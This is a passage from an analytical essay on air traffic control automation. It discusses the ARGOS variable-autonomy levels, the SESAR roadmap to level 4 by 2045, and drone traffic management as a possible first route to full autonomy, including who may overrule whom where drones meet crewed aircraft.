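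This makes the intermediate stage safer than Path A's, because controllers keep real work and nobody has to approve a stream of machine proposals. The remaining danger is mostly in interactions between flights handled by controllers and flights handled by the computer. The Delft experiments indicate that this danger shrinks if interacting flights are assigned together, either to the controllers or to the computer, and if the computer is programmed with the same local agreements that controllers use.

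Level 3 of ARGOS is harder to defend. The software would control all flights, and the controller would monitor it when asked or take flights back. That looks much like the monitoring stage that Path B was supposed to avoid, and it would come after controllers had given up the basic traffic. Unless Maastricht limits level 3 to traffic that one person could recover by hand, or has a backup program ready, Path B only postpones the problem with Path A.

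The public could misjudge full autonomy from the safety record of this stage. If a muddled handover caused a collision, people might reject full autonomy, although a fully autonomous system would have had no such handover. They might also accept software that could not operate safely without skilled controllers, because those controllers had prevented every collision.

### A European timetable that stops short of full autonomy

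The SESAR Joint Undertaking gives dates for the levels on its own automation scale. Software at level 2 proposes the best solution, and software at level 4 runs by itself within set limits.

| Target date | Level for air traffic management in Europe |
|---|---|
| 2030 | Level 0, with more machine learning in support tools |
| 2035 | Level 2 |
| 2045 | Level 4 for certain phases of flight, and lower when conditions require it |

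Level 3, the supervisor role, has no target date, although level 4 relies on it as a fallback. Controllers in 2045 would therefore have to supervise mainly when something unusual was happening, which is when supervision is hardest.

The timetable also stops before full autonomy. The previous edition of the plan included a level 5 with no human operator, but de Rooij notes that this level was meant only for unmanned traffic and that the 2025 edition dropped it. Official European policy is therefore evidence that planners see variable autonomy as the end goal, not as a way to reach full autonomy.

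The roadmap expects automation to handle situations, including unusual ones in certain phases of flight, at least as well as when a person is involved. If it does, however, the question could reopen, because airlines and governments will ask why they are still paying for the person. The replayed rescues would then be important evidence of whether the person had still been contributing anything.

Dates like these deserve some scepticism. In 1987, Hunt and Zellweger wrote that the FAA's new computer system would lead to highly automated control by the turn of the century. Software is far better now, so their mistake doesn't prove that 2045 is too early, and the technology could be ready well before then. But full autonomy also requires certification, equipped aircraft and willing controllers, which better software alone does not provide.

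Traffic growth may add pressure to accept automation. sUAS News' *SESAR* (2026) describes HAVEN, a SESAR-supported project to design a blueprint for a more automated control platform, and cites a forecast of 50% more traffic by 2040. Overloaded centres might accept a system sooner because they need it, and could do so before there is enough evidence to justify it.

### The route through drone traffic

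Full autonomy may arrive first in work that controllers have never done, such as managing drones that fly low over cities. These drones are too numerous and unpredictable for a person to separate one by one, and if they have their own airspace, they do not mix with airliners. Software could manage them from the first day, without a stage of variable autonomy or the need to gain controllers' acceptance.

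Such services are beginning to appear. AIN reported in May 2025 that EASA had certified Anra Technologies as the first service provider for U-space, Europe's set of digital traffic services for drones. In Canada, Indra is building a platform for the national control provider, with the first drone traffic functions due in 2029, according to AIN. SkyGrid's *Strata Traffic Management* advertises automated separation for dense low-altitude traffic that shifts responsibility from controllers to automatic resolutions, but this is a vendor's description of its own product. Anra's certification does not by itself show that regulators have accepted unsupervised separation.

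Kistan and colleagues called variable autonomy a key step. They also expected autonomy to enter air traffic control through its connections with drone traffic, because they considered their own industry conservative. They cite practitioners who think that systems developed for low altitudes may soon be used at higher ones. If that happens, variable autonomy in control centres may not be the main route to full autonomy.

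Software failures would be much easier to see in a drone record than in ARGOS's, because no controllers would step in to prevent them and nobody would have to reconstruct them from replays. But the drone record would cover small aircraft that carry nobody and can often hover or land at once, so it would be less relevant than ARGOS's to passenger aircraft. People may also accept a failure rate for parcels that they would never accept for passengers.

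Controllers also remain involved when unmanned aircraft fly in separate airspace. In a German study that Kistan and colleagues describe, simulated unmanned freighters flew in formation through reserved corridors. The trailing aircraft used 15% less fuel, but the controllers had more work than usual.

Someone also has to decide who may overrule whom where drones and crewed aircraft meet. Kistan and colleagues ask whether a drone traffic system could change its missions and airspace boundaries by itself, or ignore an air traffic control instruction for local or commercial reasons. If a drone leaves its zone and heads for an approach path, the controller may have to turn an airliner away while the drone system brings the drone back. The rules must then specify which aircraft each may direct and when that authority ends. Drone traffic may reach full autonomy without first going through variable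 autonomy and still need rules for transferring authority where it meets crewed aircraft.
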